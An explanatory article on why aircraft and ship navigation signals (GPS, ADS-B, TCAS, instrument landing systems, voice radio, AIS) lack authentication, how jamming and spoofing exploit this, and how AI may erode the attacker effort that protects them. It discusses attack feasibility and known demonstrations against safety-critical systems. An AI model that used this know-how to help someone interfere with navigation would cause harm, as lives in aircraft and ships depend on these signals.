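# Aviation, Shipping and Navigation Systems Protected Mainly by Attacker Effort, and How AI Erodes That Protection

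## What does it mean for safety to rest on attacker effort?

Aircraft and ships depend on radio signals to work out their position from satellites, broadcast it to controllers and nearby traffic, and avoid collisions. Many of these signals carry no proof of who sent them, so a receiver has no direct way to tell a genuine signal from a false one. Engineers have discussed this weakness in public for years, yet most flights and voyages go ahead without anyone trying to exploit it.

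Protection is effort-based when an attack is possible but people are safe because it is expensive, difficult or risky to carry out. Attacker effort is the knowledge, skill, time, equipment and physical access that an attack requires, plus the risk of getting caught. An attacker has to learn how the signals behave, for instance, and get close enough to the target.

A barrier, by contrast, stops an attack however much effort the attacker spends, within realistic limits. The standard example is a cryptographic signature. The sender uses a secret key to compute a short code from the message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the code. Without the secret key, nobody can produce a valid code in any practical amount of time. Physical design can also provide a barrier. Steffenson's *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*, an opinion piece from the US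 government's Idaho National Laboratory, urges operators of power and water systems to engineer their most catastrophic failures "out of digital reach". A mechanical relief valve on a pressure tank does roughly this. It opens when the pressure gets too high, whatever an intruder has done to the computer that runs the pump, and keeps the tank from bursting.

Most protection in ordinary life comes from neither cryptography nor mechanical devices such as valves. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), one of the founding papers of computer security, allows that "contracts, ignorance, or barbed wire fences" outside the machine may provide part of the protection. A fence protects by making an attack take more effort. Contracts and ignorance work differently, though they are easily mistaken for protection by effort.

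Secrecy protects a system when nobody attacks because nobody knows about the weakness. Publishing the weakness can quickly end that protection for every user at once. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers against relying on secrecy, and thought it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret. This applies fairly strongly to aviation and shipping, because manufacturers in many countries need the signal formats to build equipment that works together. Protection that rests on attacker effort can survive publication, because exploiting a weakness takes much more work than reading about it.

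Contracts, like criminal law, work by deterrence. The attacker could carry out the attack, perhaps easily, but fears the consequences. Deterrence overlaps with effort, because hiding takes work and an attacker weighs the risk of discovery along with that work. But the fear of punishment depends on who the attacker is. Prosecution may not deter a government agency operating from its own territory or a person who expects to die in the attack, though both would still need the equipment and the skill.

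### The work factor

Saltzer and Schroeder borrowed the idea of a "work factor" from analysts of physical security. It compares the effort needed to get round a protection with the resources of a potential attacker. Their example was a four-letter password, which has 26⁴, or 456,976, possibilities. Someone who types one guess every ten seconds, day and night, needs about 53 days to try them all, and may well give up. A computer that tries a million passwords a second needs less than half a second, so the same password gives far less protection against an attacker who has one.

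The same arithmetic shows that a barrier differs from protection by effort in degree. Twelve letters give about 9.5 × 10¹⁶ possibilities, which that computer would need some 3,000 years to try. A machine a million times faster would need little more than a day, so even twelve letters only delay an attacker. Cryptographers choose keys long enough that no foreseeable improvement in computers would make guessing them practical. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a computer testing a trillion of them every second would need around 10¹⁹ years, provided that guessing is the only way in.

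That proviso often isn't met. Saltzer and Schroeder listed the work factor as a principle that applies "only imperfectly" to computers, because many protections do not allow the calculation. No systematic attack on them exists, so an attacker must wait for a hardware fault or search for a mistake in the system's implementation, and nobody can reliably estimate how long either will take.

The effort needed to fake a radio signal that carries no proof of origin can't be calculated by counting possible passwords or lock combinations. An attacker has to learn the technique, buy equipment, travel and avoid being caught, and the effort this takes varies between attackers and changes as tools improve. Security standards do assign scores, called attack potential, but these rest on expert judgement and are not exact counts like the 456,976 above.

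### Why most known weaknesses go unused

Many easy attacks never happen, which suggests that effort does more to protect people than make attacks too hard. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by the Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley, examines why. Very large numbers of people choose bad passwords, reuse them and ignore security warnings, yet most come to no harm in a given year. If a system were only as strong as its weakest link, as security engineers like to say, most internet users would be in constant trouble.

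Their answer is that an attacker who goes after people in bulk has to make a profit on average. In simplified form, the expected gain from an attack on a whole population is

U = (1 − p) × Σ sᵢgᵢ − C

where sᵢ is the chance that the attack succeeds against person i, gᵢ is what the attacker would gain from that person, p is the chance that somebody else (a bank's fraud department, say) stops the theft anyway, and C is the cost of attacking everyone. If U is negative, the attack does not pay, even when some of the people in the sum would be easy and lucrative victims. The attacker cannot pick them out in advance.

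Suppose that 1% of a bank's customers use their dog's name as their password, and that software can discover the dog's name for 1% of customers and the bank username for 1%. Multiplying these rates gives one open account for every million people attacked. If a hundred criminals try this, they all reach the same account and must share it. The dog owner is safe because most other customers are more careful, so too few make the same mistake for the attack to be worth the trouble.

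Herley's later article, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, applies this to attacks that need individual attention. Sending a million fraudulent emails takes little more effort than sending a thousand, but standing close enough to a million people to read their screens takes vastly more effort than standing close to one. Any attack that needs research on the victim, or presence near the victim, has this problem, so the attacker also needs an easy way to find good targets. If one target in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker needs one success in twenty attempts to break even, then the attacker must find a visible feature that is 500 times more common among the good targets than among the rest. Herley concluded that most assets escape "not because they are impregnable but because they are not targeted".

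Records of real attacks are consistent with this. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, cite earlier findings that web attacks used only about 100 of the 50,000 vulnerabilities in public databases. They explain that building a new attack has a large fixed cost, so mass attackers delay it as long as the old one still works on enough machines. Their own test, on two million attack signatures recorded by the security firm Symantec, supported the prediction that such attackers prefer easy vulnerabilities and are slow to adopt new ones. *Measuring the Exploitation of Weaknesses in the Wild* (2024) counted types of flaw instead of individual flaws. It found that attackers used only 8% of the types in every 30-day window, although more than 227,000 individual vulnerabilities were known.

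This evidence all comes from computers and the internet, and the economic argument covers attackers who want money. Florêncio and Herley expressly excluded revenge, curiosity and the determined pursuit of one victim. When an attacker has already chosen a target, averages across targets are irrelevant and the weakest link matters again. A military force that jams satellite signals near a front line does not need to recover the cost. Protection based on attacker effort is therefore good at deterring opportunists across a large population, but much weaker at protecting any particular ship or aircraft.

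Protection that rests on attacker effort can also disappear without any change in the system it protects. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, calculate a criminal's gain as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a weakness and building the attack. A program with 10,000 users is cheaper to attack than one with ten million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so criminals leave small targets alone. If the cost of an attack falls far enough, small targets become profitable. Specialised equipment on ships and aircraft looks more like the small program than the large one, at least for a thief.

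### Six components of effort

A new tool rarely reduces all the kinds of effort an attack takes, so it helps to split effort into six components when working out the tool's effect. A common front-door lock illustrates all six. Locksmiths, and anyone who has looked into it, know that many such locks can be opened without the key, but households still rely on them.

| Component | What the attacker needs | At the front door |
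|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | To know that the weakness exists and how it works | Knowing that this type of lock opens without its key |
| Skill | The practised ability to make it work | A trained hand |
| Working time | Hours of preparation, and time for the attack itself | Weeks of practice, then minutes on the doorstep |
| Equipment | Tools, and the money or contacts to get them | A locksmith's tools |
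| Physical presence | To be at the target or near it | Standing at this door, in this street |
| Exposure to discovery | To accept the chance that someone notices the attack or traces it | Neighbours, noise, scratches on the metal |

Schneier (2026), in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, uses the history of hacking to separate ability, which is what people can do, from skill, which is what they have learned to do. In 1998, members of a hacker group told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in half an hour. The claim was partly bravado, but it rested on real expertise. Later hackers ran tools that others had written and understood almost nothing about them, so they had the ability without the skill. Schneier argues that AI is widening this gap faster than earlier tools did. Schneier also thinks that long training instils a moral code, which is why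 so few doctors become poisoners. That is plausible, though the essay offers no measurements. If it is right, a tool that replaces training removes a moral restraint as well as the time and effort of learning.

Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated the risk of discovery with an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can easily get at the papers, but only by wrecking the cabinet, so the owner will know. They doubted that computers could offer the same assurance, since a clever intruder can undo the damage and alter the records. A radio transmission leaves no damage to find either, so once it stops, the evidence is whatever other receivers happened to record.

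The components of effort can partly replace one another. Better tools reduce the skill that a job needs, and money buys time in the form of other people's labour. But a burglar with perfect knowledge and an excellent tool still has to stand on the doorstep. If a video explained the lock to everyone and a cheap gadget did the delicate part, the effort in three or four rows of the table would fall, but burglaries might not increase, because the neighbours were the real protection. If the owner could instead open the lock over the internet, and it had a flaw, an attacker in another country could try thousands of doors overnight. Presence would no longer limit the attack, and whatever knowledge and skill it still took would be most of the protection, so the same video or gadget would do far more harm. Allodi and colleagues caution against relying on presence alone, because criminals who attack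 chip-and-PIN payment cards need physical access and still update their methods quickly.

### Satellite navigation and the ways to interfere with it

Global navigation satellite systems, or GNSS, include the American GPS and the European Galileo. Each satellite continuously broadcasts the time and its own orbit. A receiver records when each signal arrives and turns the delay into a distance. It needs at least four satellites because it must solve for four unknowns, its three position coordinates and the error of its own inexpensive clock. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so tiny errors in timing become large errors in position. The receiver transmits nothing, and the signals it picks up are very faint after travelling some 20,000 kilometres. Many machines use GNSS only as a clock.

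Jamming means drowning out those faint signals so that the receiver loses its position. The attacker only has to transmit a stronger signal, not imitate the real ones. The receiver will often show that it has no position, which warns the crew, but they still have to manage without it.

Spoofing means sending false satellite signals so that the receiver computes a wrong position or time. It takes more effort, because the receiver must treat the false signals as real. It can also be harder to notice, because the display may show a normal-looking position that is miles off, and other equipment on board may keep using it.

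Authentication checks that a signal or message comes from its claimed sender and has not been altered. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that when people log in to computers over lines that cannot be fully trusted, security must depend on identification that is either secret or unforgeable. The original civil GPS signal had neither kind, since its designers published the format so that anyone could build a receiver. A sound cryptographic signature can be a barrier against forged messages, but it does not stop jamming, because a receiver that picks up only noise has no signature to check.

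For signals without authentication, much of the protection comes from the six components of attacker effort in the table. These can change, some quickly and some hardly at all, while the weakness stays the same for decades. Software can spread knowledge, and perhaps replace skill and working time, far more easily than it can put a transmitter near a runway or a shipping lane. What happens to a known, unfixed weakness when only some components of effort fall?

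## Which signals do aircraft and ships accept without proof?

The effect of reduced attacker effort varies by signal, because each signal takes different work to attack and gives crews different ways to notice an attack. An airliner uses more than a dozen radio technologies during a flight. Strohmeier, Schäfer and colleagues (2016), in *On Perception and Reality in Wireless Air Traffic Communications Security*, judged all of them insecure in principle, because security had never been part of the design. They traced this to assumptions that civil aviation inherited from the military along with its radar and radios. These were that only an armed force would have the technology to interfere, that nobody else could afford the equipment, and that an attacker would need an insider's knowledge. All three barriers are forms of attacker effort, and by 2016 cheap radios that software can reprogram,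 public specifications and enthusiasts' websites had lowered them.

Aviation and shipping are also protected by redundancy, which depends little on how much effort an attack takes. Crews and controllers usually have a second source for the same information, and aviation has procedures for using it when the first source fails. Redundancy does not stop anyone from sending a false signal, but it lets people notice that the signal is false and carry on without it. Designers provided it for breakdowns, so it works against an attacker only if the second source is independent of the first and someone checks it.

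### Satellite positions

A GNSS receiver gives an aircraft or ship its position, its speed and the exact time. Civil satellite signals still carry no authentication, with one recent exception, and this weakness has been publicly known since the early 1990s at the latest (Felux, Lenders and colleagues, 2025, *Navigating Turbulence*). The exception is a Galileo service that lets receivers check where its navigation data came from. Airliners don't benefit from it yet, because the avionics that the major manufacturers install use only GPS.

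Receivers can check satellites against one another only when they receive more than the four needed to calculate a position. With four, almost any set of measurements produces an answer. With five, measurements that do not fit a single position show that at least one is wrong, but the receiver cannot tell which. With six, it can leave out each satellite in turn and keep the group of five that agrees. This catches one faulty satellite, but it offers much less protection against a transmitter that imitates the whole set, because false signals that agree with one another produce no mismatch to detect.

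The more useful checks come from outside the satellite system. Inertial systems measure an aircraft's acceleration and turning and add these up from a known starting point to estimate its position. An attacker can't forge these measurements by radio, but the errors grow with time. Ground beacons supply a distance or a bearing, and a controller with radar can tell a crew its position. According to Felux and colleagues, most passenger aircraft have proved good at detecting spoofing and excluding GPS from the position calculation. Smaller aircraft may have only GPS to navigate by.

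Spoofing tools became easier to obtain from the early 2000s, but widespread spoofing of aircraft began only in the autumn of 2023, around war zones. The gap of some thirty years between publication and regular use is consistent with the effort of spoofing having protected aircraft, though a lack of motive would also explain it. The need to be physically present protects an aircraft less than it protects a house, because an aircraft at cruising altitude can be in line of sight of a transmitter as much as 300 miles away, and the attacker may be in another country.

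### How one false position spreads

On an aircraft, the GNSS receiver feeds several systems, and only some of them compare its output with anything else.

A false GPS position is most visible on the cockpit map. If the aircraft does not reject it, the map shows the aircraft in the wrong place, and a crew or autopilot following the map may go off course. In one laboratory test, a unit in Switzerland displayed a position in Scandinavia. Felux and colleagues call large deviations in flight very rare. Airliners also use GPS to correct the drift of their inertial sensors, so a false position that passes the aircraft's checks can corrupt the inertial backup too.

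GNSS also supplies the time. When a false signal carries the wrong time, the aircraft's clock and the satellite time no longer match, and the crew may lose the data link they use to exchange text messages with controllers. That link is hard to replace over oceans, where aircraft are beyond the range of ordinary voice radio.

TAWS compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain. If a false position places an aircraft in the mountains when it is actually over the sea, the crew can get an urgent warning to climb. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA (2026), lists such alerts among the common symptoms of spoofing, along with time shifts and disagreements between navigation systems. A sudden climb is dangerous if it takes the aircraft into airspace that the controller has assigned to another aircraft. Crews who hear repeated false warnings may also be slow to obey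 a real one.

Finally, ADS-B spreads GPS errors, because most aircraft broadcast their GPS position without blending in inertial data. Controllers and nearby aircraft can therefore receive a false position even while the crew's own map, which does use inertial data, is correct. The broadcasts are also useful to researchers, who can map the interference with receivers on the ground.

*Spectrum of Liability* (Longo, Merlo and colleagues, 2026) describes a modern ship's bridge where the electronic chart, the radar's chart overlay and the voyage recorder all use the same position and time. If that position is false, the chart shows the ship in the wrong place, and the recorder saves the same error for investigators. The AIS transponder also broadcasts the false position to nearby ships and monitoring services.

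Radar, gyrocompass, depth and speed measurements do not need satellites, so a watchful officer can check the chart's position against the coastline on the radar or the depth under the keel. When GNSS disappears, the electronic chart can estimate the position from the last known one, using heading and speed. This is a weaker safeguard, because an uncorrected two-knot current puts the estimate 20 nautical miles off after ten hours. One ship that lost GPS in the Red Sea and relied on such an estimate ran onto a coral reef more than 40 nautical miles from the position its chart showed.

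### ADS-B

ADS-B, which has no authentication, broadcasts an aircraft's position and velocity twice a second and its identity every five seconds, along with details such as emergency codes. Controllers use the broadcasts to follow traffic, and suitably equipped aircraft use them to see one another. American and European regulators made the system compulsory from 2020 because it costs less than radar and gives more accurate positions.

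The weakness became widely known in 2012, when the researchers Costin and Francillon described how outsiders could eavesdrop on ADS-B, jam it, or insert and alter messages. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) still cites their list. Published demonstrations have since produced false aircraft and false tracks for real ones. A receiver that looks only at the message cannot tell a false aircraft from a real one. Strohmeier and colleagues called inserting false aircraft trivial and noted that ordinary commercial hardware was enough.

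Controllers can also detect a false aircraft with primary radar, which gets an echo only from a solid object. It supplies neither identity nor altitude, however, and authorities are gradually retiring it. Jamming it takes so much power that it remains a military capability. Controllers can also locate the sender of a message by multilateration, which uses differences in arrival time. If a signal reaches one ground station a millionth of a second later than another, the sender is 300 metres farther from the first station. Each pair of stations narrows the sender's position to a curved surface, and four or more stations together fix a point. The method does not use the position reported in the message, so a transmitter on a hillside appears on the hillside. Multilateration is expensive to install, however, and controllers' displays still take identity and altitude from the messages. A well-coordinated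 attacker could also, in theory, deceive multilateration.

Authenticating ADS-B messages would solve only part of the problem. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (Ghazanfari, Sharifi et al., 2026) still describes authenticated ADS-B as under exploration, and *Toward Realization of Low-Altitude Economy Networks* (2025) points out that it would require changes to existing aircraft and traffic systems. An aircraft whose GNSS receiver had accepted a false position would still sign and broadcast that position, because a signature proves only who sent the message. Confirming that the position is right would require authentic GNSS signals or an independent sensor.

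### TCAS

TCAS is the last safeguard against a mid-air collision and works without help from the ground. It sends queries to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude. TCAS calculates the distance from the delay, as the signals take about 33 microseconds to travel to an aircraft five kilometres away and back. If the other aircraft comes too close, TCAS first alerts the pilots and then issues a resolution advisory, which is a command to climb or descend.

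Pilots must follow a resolution advisory at once, even against a controller's instruction, and controllers may not interfere. If one crew follows TCAS and the other follows the controller, their aircraft can collide, as two did over Überlingen, in southern Germany, in 2002. But the rule also removes most of the redundancy, because the aircraft is already climbing or descending by the time the crew can look out of the window or a controller can look for the intruder on radar.

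TCAS, the aircraft collision avoidance system, cannot verify who sent the replies it receives. Strohmeier and colleagues described in 2016 how false replies could make it react to aircraft that were not there. For years this remained theory, because every attempt failed at the distance measurement. Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues first succeeded in 2024, as reported in *On a Collision Course*. On a certified aircraft test system, they took full control of the collision display and set off resolution advisories, and they calculated that an attacker could do this from a few kilometres away. They used commercial hardware, so the distance check had stopped earlier attempts only because getting past it took skill.

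### An official judgement that leans on effort

About five months later, on 21 January 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2025) responded with an advisory, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*, covering two flaws. One lets an attacker make fake aircraft appear on cockpit displays, possibly with unwanted resolution advisories, and CISA stated that no mitigation existed. The other lets an attacker switch off resolution advisories on aircraft with older transponders, and airlines can remove this flaw completely by upgrading.

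CISA confirmed that both TCAS flaws could be exploited in a laboratory, but wrote that they require "very specific conditions" and "are unlikely to be exploited outside of a lab setting". It added that it knew of no public exploitation, that nobody could exploit the flaws remotely, and that attack complexity was high. For the flaw without a mitigation, CISA's only reassurance was that an attacker would need skill, opportunity and proximity to the target. It cited no feature of TCAS that would reject the false replies.

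The advisory also contains scores from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which combines the harm an attack can do with the difficulty of carrying it out, on a scale from 0 to 10. The fake-aircraft flaw scored 6.1, a medium rating, with attack complexity set to high. Changing only that entry to low would bring the score to 7.4, a high rating, so a better tool could raise the rating without any change to TCAS. CISA used the same paragraph on high complexity for both flaws, yet it set complexity to low when scoring the flaw that switches off resolution advisories, which received 8.2.

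Over about three hours on 1 March 2025, airliners approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport received commands to descend to avoid traffic that no pilot saw and no controller had on radar. Two senior members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) counted ten resolution advisories and three abandoned landings. They wrote that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had traced the cause to counter-drone equipment that the Secret Service had operated outside agreed limits. The Secret Service denied involvement, according to Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*.

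Longo, Ratto and colleagues (2026) interpret the same events differently in *Unknown Target*. In public flight data and recordings of the radio traffic, they found a pattern consistent with a deliberate attack, simpler than the 2024 one, and they reproduced its main effect on test equipment. They presented this as a direct challenge to CISA's wording. Several of them had reported the original flaws, so they were defending their own finding, and the pattern may also be consistent with an accident. The FAA had measured the radio signals themselves, so its explanation is stronger. Even so, if equipment meant for drones can set off resolution advisories by mistake, the conditions for false alerts are less unusual than CISA's advisory implied, though such an accident would not show that an attacker could control the result.

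### Instrument landing systems

An instrument landing system guides an aircraft down to the runway with radio beams from the ground. Cockpit instruments show whether the aircraft is left or right of the centre line and above or below the correct slope. Crews depend on the system most in cloud and fog, and at some airports an aircraft without it cannot land in bad weather. Pilots, controllers and others in the 2016 survey by Strohmeier and colleagues rated its effect on safety at around 4.5 out of 5, alongside voice radio and GPS. They also thought it was among the systems least likely to be manipulated.

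The radio beams of instrument landing systems carry no authentication. Sathaye, Schepers and colleagues demonstrated false landing guidance in *Wireless Attacks on Aircraft Instrument Landing Systems* (2019). The European Union's computer emergency team, CERT-EU, had already described the attack as low-cost in a memo, *Wireless attacks on aircraft instrument landing systems* (2019), and warned that commercially available equipment might be enough to change a flight's course. Cost and equipment therefore offered little protection, and the remaining obstacles were the skill required, the need for a place to transmit from and the risk of discovery.

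A crew can check the landing guidance against its altimeters, other beacons, the satellite position and the controller's radar. In clear weather it can also look at the runway. As the cloud gets lower, the crew has fewer of these checks and less time to use them. EASA counts landing systems among the ground equipment that providers should keep running as a fallback for GNSS. This fallback guards well against jamming of satellite signals, but crews have to trust the landing system's signal as much as they trust the satellites'.

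*Safety vs. Security* (2019) tested how 30 pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 responded to simulated attacks on TCAS, the ground proximity warning system and the landing system. The attacks led to unnecessary avoidance manoeuvres, abandoned approaches and diversions. In 38% of cases, the pilots switched off the affected safety system. This is a reasonable response to false alarms, but it leaves the aircraft without the system when there is a real risk of hitting terrain or another aircraft. All but two of the pilots thought simulator training for such attacks could be valuable.

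### Air traffic voice radio

Controllers give nearly all their instructions by voice over analogue radio, and pilots acknowledge them the same way. Anyone with a suitable transmitter can join in, and this has been obvious for as long as voice radio has existed. Armed forces have a procedure for challenging a speaker to prove who they are, but civil flights don't use it because it takes time and radio capacity.

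Attacker effort does very little to protect voice radio between pilots and controllers. One respondent in the 2016 survey complained that anyone could buy an aviation radio without a licence, and others reported pirate stations and impostors on control tower frequencies. People on the channel usually notice an intruder from an unfamiliar voice or a change in signal strength. Pilots also repeat instructions aloud, so the real controller hears a crew accept an order that the controller never gave. Radar then shows whether the aircraft is doing as it should. Ghazanfari and colleagues now list cloned voices among the threats to this channel. A convincing clone would make an intruder harder to recognise by voice, but the other checks would remain.

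Jamming is harder to cope with because civil aviation has no real substitute for the voice channel where no text link exists, and losing that channel over a crowded area is a serious danger. The text link reduces mishearing and keeps a record, but it also lacks authentication, and nobody can recognise a sender's voice in a typed message. Fewer than 10% of the survey's respondents knew that this link was unprotected.

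### AIS

AIS does for ships roughly what ADS-B does for aircraft. Each ship broadcasts its identity, position, course and speed every few seconds or minutes, depending on its type and speed. The International Maritime Organization requires the equipment on all passenger ships and on other vessels above 300 gross tons (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026, *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*). Officers use AIS to see traffic, and coastal authorities and commercial services use it to follow ships far beyond the horizon.

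False information can enter in at least three ways. If a ship's GNSS receiver accepts a false position, the crew will unknowingly broadcast it. An outsider can send false messages, an attack that researchers had demonstrated by the mid-2010s. Longo and colleagues describe the messages as easy to manipulate. A crew can also falsify its own ship's broadcasts, which Raymaker and colleagues call self-spoofing. Signatures would not prevent this, because the crew is the legitimate sender.

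Radar and a lookout give a ship's crew good independent checks on AIS reports of nearby vessels, because a vessel that exists only in AIS returns no radar echo. An analyst tracking ships by satellite has neither check, so the same false message may be only a nuisance to the crew but deceive the analyst, with no extra effort by the attacker.

### Redundancy needs somebody to be suspicious

A controller in Germany told Strohmeier and colleagues that if a system were lost, "there are still backup systems and cross-check possibilities". Backup procedures do help with a lost system, but they begin when something stops working, and a system receiving well-forged signals still appears to work. Strohmeier and colleagues concluded that redundancy is effective in many cases but fails when users suspect nothing or when an attack affects several systems together.

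A survey of 242 people suggests that many in aviation trusted unsecured signals. More than 40% of respondents, and about 60% of the controllers among them, believed that the transponder replies that controllers' screens depend on had built-in security. Only a quarter knew that TCAS had none. The respondents came from company mailing lists and pilots' forums, so they may not represent the whole profession. A decade of publicity about GNSS has also probably made crews warier, at least of satellite positions.

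In the table, "redundancy" marks cases where a second source of information does more than attacker effort to prevent harm from a false signal.

| Signal | When the weakness became public | Authentication today | Independent checks | What mainly limits attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil GNSS | Early 1990s or before | None on GPS; available on Galileo | Inertial sensors, ground beacons and controllers' radar; at sea, radar, depth and lookout | Redundancy on airliners and well-watched ships; effort on small aircraft with GPS alone |
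| ADS-B | 2012 | None | Radar and multilateration | Redundancy where either covers the area; effort elsewhere |
| TCAS | 2016 or before in theory, 2024 in the laboratory | None | Pilots' view and controllers' radar, usually too late to prevent the manoeuvre | Effort, chiefly skill and nearness to the aircraft |
| Instrument landing system | 2016 or before in principle, 2019 by demonstration | None | View of the runway, altimeters, other beacons, radar | Redundancy in clear weather; largely effort in low cloud |
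| Air traffic voice radio | From the start | None on civil flights | Familiar voices, repeated instructions, radar | Redundancy against impostors; effort and fear of discovery against jamming |
| AIS | By the mid-2010s | None | Radar and lookout on nearby ships; few for distant observers | Redundancy near the ship; little of either for those watching from afar |

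## What has interference with satellite navigation done to aircraft?

Jamming and spoofing are now routine for flights in much of eastern Europe, the Middle East and southern Asia. Airliners have mostly kept flying safely. IATA (2026), the trade association of the world's airlines, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million, down from 1.42 in 2024. The most common kinds were tail strikes, landing gear events, aircraft running off the runway and damage on the ground, which mostly have no obvious link to satellite navigation. But these figures exclude private jets and aircraft under 5,700 kilograms, and interference can cause considerable trouble on board without causing an accident.

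### How an aircraft's broadcasts reveal interference

Most public maps of interference are based on ADS-B, the system aircraft use to broadcast their position. Aircraft also broadcast a quality figure from 0 to 11, which indicates how far off that position could be. At 11, the true position lies within 7.5 metres. At 0, the uncertainty is more than 20 nautical miles, so controllers can't use the position to keep aircraft apart. EASA treats 7 as the line between good and bad quality.

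A single aircraft with a bad figure may have a faulty receiver, so EASA looks only at regions with enough traffic and requires several aircraft to show bad figures in the same area. EASA also counts an aircraft only if that aircraft broadcast good figures for long enough earlier in the same flight. For each day, it divides the number of aircraft with bad figures by the total number of aircraft, then averages these daily shares over 7 and 30 days.

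Spoofing needs another test, because a receiver that has accepted a consistent set of false signals can report high quality for a position hundreds of kilometres wrong. *Global Incidents of Aviation Spoofing in 2024-2025*, a 2026 Stanford University study by Lo, Liu and colleagues, describes several ways to detect this. The simplest is to look for impossible jumps. An airliner cruising at 900 kilometres an hour moves about 125 metres between two broadcasts half a second apart, so a jump of 100 kilometres can't be real. Another sign is several aircraft reporting the same spot at the same moment. A third is a GPS altitude that suddenly departs from the altitude the aircraft measures by air pressure, which a false satellite signal shouldn't affect.

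EASA's list of 25 November 2026 contains 43 flight information regions (blocks of airspace, each under one control authority) that interference had affected in the previous seven days, and 49 over thirty days. Ankara came first for both periods. Ten of the 43 are Russian, and the others include Yangon, Lahore, Bangkok, Delhi, Addis Ababa and Mogadishu. EASA marked six of the 43 for spoofing, including the Emirates, Jeddah and Sofia.

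The method works only where airliners fly and somebody on the ground receives their broadcasts. Lo and colleagues found spoofing near the India-Pakistan border regularly from about the end of May 2024, except for a gap in late April and early May 2025, when the two countries were fighting in the air. Most likely, airliners stayed away, so none were there to record the spoofing. Much of Russia is also poorly covered because few receivers there share their data. The method can therefore miss spoofing in a region just when flying there is most dangerous, although that matters less to airlines if they have already stopped flying there.

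### Almost 123,000 flights

The best-known figure for the scale of interference, 122,607 affected flights in the first four months of 2025, comes from the same kind of data. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Sweden compiled the data for the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, and it appears in ICAO's *Infraction of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2025). The count rose every month, from 23,438 in January to 41,282 in April. The share of flights affected in the six countries' airspace rose from about 7.5% in May 2024 to about 27.4% in April 2025, and passed 42% in some regions.

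"Affected" here means that interference degraded the position an aircraft broadcast. Headlines such as GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming* (2025) make a stronger claim. Some of these flights surely were disrupted, but an airliner with good inertial sensors and ground beacons in range can lose GPS for some minutes and still fly its planned route. A count based on broadcast quality can't distinguish that flight from one that had to divert.

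The governments' figure for spoofing is far smaller. Between November 2024 and February 2025, they found 293 flights whose broadcasts placed them on a circular track around Rostov, in southern Russia. These flights sent more than 21,000 false positions, or about 70 each. The governments also had data on flights spoofed from other sites, so the total is higher, but most of the interference was evidently jamming.

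The six countries traced the signals to Russia with measurements from the ground and the air. In March 2025, a board of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN body that oversees radio use, agreed that the sources lay on Russian territory. The board's agreement is useful because the six countries have their own disputes with Russia. ICAO's Council gave Russia thirty days to respond and received no reply. ICAO's Assembly then concluded that Russia had violated the convention on civil aviation, according to Latvia's Civil Aviation Agency.

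### Why pilots' reports miss most of it

*GNSS Vulnerabilities and Emerging Threats* (Berz, 2026) compares pilots' reports with automatic detections of jamming or spoofing over six months. Berz is head of navigation at EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management across Europe. In December 2025, pilots filed 41 reports, while monitoring detected 1,568 cases. In May 2026, they filed 243 reports, against 3,964 detections. Over the six months, reports ranged from 2.6% to 8.1% of detections.

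The undercount also makes the interference appear to have grown faster than it did. Reports rose almost sixfold between those two months, while detections rose only two and a half times.

Part of the gap is deliberate. European safety analysts decided that reports of jamming with no effect on safety took everyone a lot of work and added little to what ADS-B already showed. EASA's published guidance therefore lets airlines skip those reports, and lets air traffic services combine a whole episode into one report. It still asks for a report of every spoofing event, because spoofing keeps producing new effects. Some interference probably also goes unreported because people are used to it. Berz writes that flying with compromised satellite navigation has become normal operations in some airspace.

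Incidents that are reported can still be hard to count. The Swedish transport agency, Transportstyrelsen, noted in its airline newsletter *Nyheter för flygbolag oktober 2025* (2025) that carriers were coding the same kind of event differently, and asked them to agree on one code so that its statistics would be correct. The Insider reported that Sweden's count rose from 55 incidents in 2023 to 495 in 2024, and had reached 733 in 2025 by 28 August. Changes in coding could not easily explain a ninefold rise in one year, but the exact multiple is not very reliable.

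The same caution applies to the most widely quoted figures in IATA's 2025 safety report. Airlines' reports of jamming were 67% higher in 2025 than in 2023, and reports of GPS spoofing were 193% higher. But a year earlier, IATA had announced that reports of interference rose 175% and reports of spoofing 500% between 2023 and 2024, according to IT-Online. If IATA counted the same way both times, and spoofing reports in 2023 are set at 100, they reached 600 in 2024 and fell to 293 in 2025. So reports of spoofing apparently halved in the latest year, but a reader of the press release alone would see only that they had almost tripled since 2023.

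Whether spoofing itself halved is another matter. IATA has a second source, data that aircraft record automatically, and published it in IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026). GPS signal losses per thousand flights went as follows:

| Year | GPS losses per 1,000 flights |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 28.1 |
| 2022 | 30.9 |
| 2023 | 39.9 |
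| 2024 | 56.1 |
| 2025 (provisional) | 57.1 |

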